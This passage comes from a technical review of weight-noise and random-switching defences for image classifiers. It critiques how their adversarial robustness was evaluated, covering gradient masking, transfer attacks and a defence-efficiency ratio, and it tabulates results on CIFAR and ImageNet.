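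CTRW was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the network without random weights on clean images, 17 points more accurate under PGD and 26 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Learning the noise instead of fixing it added 1.7 points under PGD. Fixing $\sigma$ at the upper bound gave an accuracy of only 66.06%.

Ma and colleagues also varied the total noise directly. Raising it from 1 to 1,024 increased robust accuracy from 54.59% to 67.72%, and the best value was 2,048, which is within the bounds. Above the upper bound, clean and robust accuracy both fell, and the gap between them stayed at around 14 points. Clean accuracy at a total of 1,024 was 85.05% in this sweep but 82.62% in the table at almost the same total, so the gain of 1.9 points may be within the variation between training runs.

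The position of the noise mattered even more than its amount. Placing it on the signal entering the first convolution worked best. Placing the random weights on the convolution's own filters, which is closer to the usual meaning of "noisy weights", gave 68.11% clean accuracy and 55.34% accuracy under PGD.

### What the published attack on CTRW misses

In the CTRW table, the attacks on the network without random weights follow the expected order, with one gradient step doing the least damage, PGD more and AutoAttack the most. With CTRW the order is reversed. A single step leaves 66.49% accuracy, 3 points less than PGD does, and PGD leaves 4 points less than AutoAttack. Athalye and colleagues put one step doing more damage than many first on their list of signs of gradient masking.

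The test procedure may explain this, because it runs every PGD step on one noise draw and then classifies the result with a new draw. Extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to noise that the classifier will not use again. That would also explain why accuracy stayed within a point of 69% from 10 steps to 100. On ImageNet the longer attack was slightly less effective, leaving accuracy at 60.16% after 50 steps, compared with 59.29% after 10.

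Liu and Wei call this kind of attack a transfer attack, because it targets one classifier and the defender then uses another. They tested the idea on diffusion defences by making perturbations for one fixed set of noise and trying them on a second fixed set. The robust accuracies were close to those that earlier papers had reported with uncontrolled noise. High accuracy in such a test shows that perturbations made for one draw of the noise seldom work on another, but it doesn't show whether some other perturbation works on most draws.

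AutoAttack's high figure may also come from its usual rule of stopping at the first misclassification, as in the tests on Imagenette.

In the paper's own tests, a five-step attack with momentum reduced accuracy to 65.47%, so robust accuracy is at most about 65%, not 69% or 74%. The main experiments include no attack that averages gradients over noise draws. Such an attack would need many draws, because the lower bound is meant to make the gradients on different draws nearly unrelated. Ten or twenty could be too few against CTRW, for the same reason that 30 may be too few against DIGN. Without results from an attack that uses more draws, it is unclear how much of CTRW's 17-point gain under PGD is real.

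### Flatter minima instead of hidden noise

Jin and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the finished network is deterministic, so ordinary AutoAttack applies. They add small noise to the weights during training to look for flatter minima, hoping to improve both accuracy and robustness instead of trading one for the other.

One method starts from TRADES with $\beta = 6$ and adds noise to the weights in its second term. Expanding the network's output around the noise-free weights splits it into the output itself, its slope with respect to the weights, and its curvature. Training then compares the clean and attacked images on all three. The slope term encourages the network to respond to a small change in its weights in the same way on both images, and the curvature term does the same at second order. The derivation uses Jensen's inequality to bound the loss of a sum by a sum of losses,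 but the inequality concerns averages and does not justify that step, so the added terms are best judged by their results.

On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy both rose by a little over one point on a large residual network (see the section on the training objective). In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues on the same architecture, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 7.5 points. At that rate, giving up 1.3 points of clean accuracy would gain about 2.7 points of robustness, so a method that improves both is more valuable than its small gains suggest.

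There is some reason for caution, because Jin and colleagues chose the weight $\eta$ of the new terms by comparing accuracies on CIFAR-10 itself. With both terms, AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 was 48.4%, 49.7%, 50.3%, 48.9% and 49.6% as $\eta$ rose from 0.05 to 0.4. They picked the value with the highest accuracy, but accuracy rose and fell across the series by more than it varied between runs.

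The results on other data and networks are more reassuring because the setting stayed the same. Each cell gives accuracy before and after adding the new terms. AWP is a stronger form of TRADES that also perturbs the weights adversarially during training.

| Network and dataset | Starting method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.2% → 62.9% | 26.9% → 27.9% |
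| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | AWP | 60.4% → 64.7% | 28.6% → 30.2% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.7% → 81.9% | 46.4% → 47.8% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.8% → 81.0% | 44.3% → 44.4% |

Robust accuracy does not fall in any of the four rows, and clean accuracy rises by more than robust accuracy in each. This is the best evidence in the literature on weight noise that both can improve at once. The gains do not depend on hiding a random draw from the attacker.

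### Defence gained per point of accuracy lost

To compare defences with different clean accuracies, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, proposed a defence efficiency score. It is the increase in the share of attacks that fail, divided by the loss of clean accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DES} = \frac{\Delta d}{\Delta t}.$$

Adversarial training that stops 56.6% of attacks at a cost of 7.11 points, for example, scores about 8.

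Hierarchical random switching randomises the network's weights instead of adding Gaussian noise. It splits the network into blocks, keeps several versions of each block with different weights, and picks one version of each at random for every prediction. Two blocks with 30 versions each give 900 possible networks. The blocks are trained in order. Once the first block's versions work, they are frozen, and the next block's versions are trained to work with any of them. Since every combination is a trained network, switching should reduce accuracy less than noise does.

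The CIFAR-10 tests used a small network that was 79.17% accurate before any defence. The average scores under PGD were 0.8 for random dropout, 6.2 for Gaussian noise, 7.4 for adversarial training and 35.4 for switching. At radius 8/255, PGD succeeded 51.1% of the time against switching and every time against dropout and Gaussian noise. The switching network lost at most 0.48 points of clean accuracy.

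The ratio is unreliable when its denominator is this small. The version with ten copies of each block lost 0.24 points of accuracy, but the standard deviation between evaluations was 0.27. Wang and colleagues add 0.2 points to every accuracy loss to keep the score from becoming too large, which greatly changes the score for switching but has almost no effect on the one for adversarial training. Switching looks much less efficient when it loses a measurable amount of accuracy. With five versions per block, going from one block to three cut the attacker's success from 85.5% to 65.9% and clean accuracy from 78.78% to 74.92%. The attacker's success therefore fell by 5.1 points for each point of accuracy lost, which is less than the average for adversarial training.

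The attacks also favoured the defence. All of them targeted one particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. EOT used ten draws, and Wang and colleagues saw no significant gain from more. However, switching defines a finite mixture, and Dbouk and Shanbhag later showed that PGD can fail to find adversarial perturbations for such mixtures even with the exact average gradient.

The robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost depends strongly on the attack. In the ablation by Stalder and colleagues, adding Gaussian noise to a network without adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 74.5% to 68.5%. For each point lost, accuracy rose by 4.2 points under plain PGD, but by only 2.0 when the attack averaged over the noise. With the bilateral filter as well, clean accuracy was 67.9%, and the gains per point lost were 5.5 and 2.8. Adding noise before filtering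 gave 18.9% accuracy under the averaged attack, compared with 15.1% for the reverse order, at about the same clean accuracy.

The next table applies the ratio to adversarially trained networks from 2026. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at radius 8/255, using a version for randomised models when the noise is on. The first row is from Stalder and colleagues, and the others are from Ye and colleagues.

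| Defence and starting network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and filter, WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 87.4% → 86.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% | 3.6 |
| DIGN, WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 82.2% → 82.3% | 47.0% → 76.1% | no loss |
| DIGN, WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 82.6% → 82.1% | 48.2% → 75.7% | 53 |
| DIGN, WRN-28-4 trained with PGD, CIFAR-10 | 83.4% → 80.0% | 49.0% → 72.5% | 7.0 |
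| DIGN, WRN-28-4, CIFAR-100 | 56.7% → 52.7% | 23.2% → 46.2% | 5.8 |
| DIGN, WRN-28-4, Tiny-ImageNet | 47.6% → 42.3% | 15.4% → 35.5% | 3.8 |

The 53 in the third row means little, because the half-point loss is smaller than the variation between training runs. The last two rows are more informative because they show that DIGN lowers clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points on datasets with 100 and 200 classes, a loss that does not appear in its CIFAR-10 results with TRADES. All of DIGN's ratios would shrink if an attack with more noise draws lowered its robust accuracy.

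Ye and colleagues also trained the noise-and-filter defence themselves, using the same type of network and number of extra synthetic images (a million) as Stalder and colleagues. They measured 85.8% clean accuracy and 59.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, the latter three points below the figure Stalder and colleagues reported. Compared with the original network without noise, this would be a gain of 1.1 points in robust accuracy and a loss of 1.6 points in clean accuracy, although the two groups' tests differ in their details.
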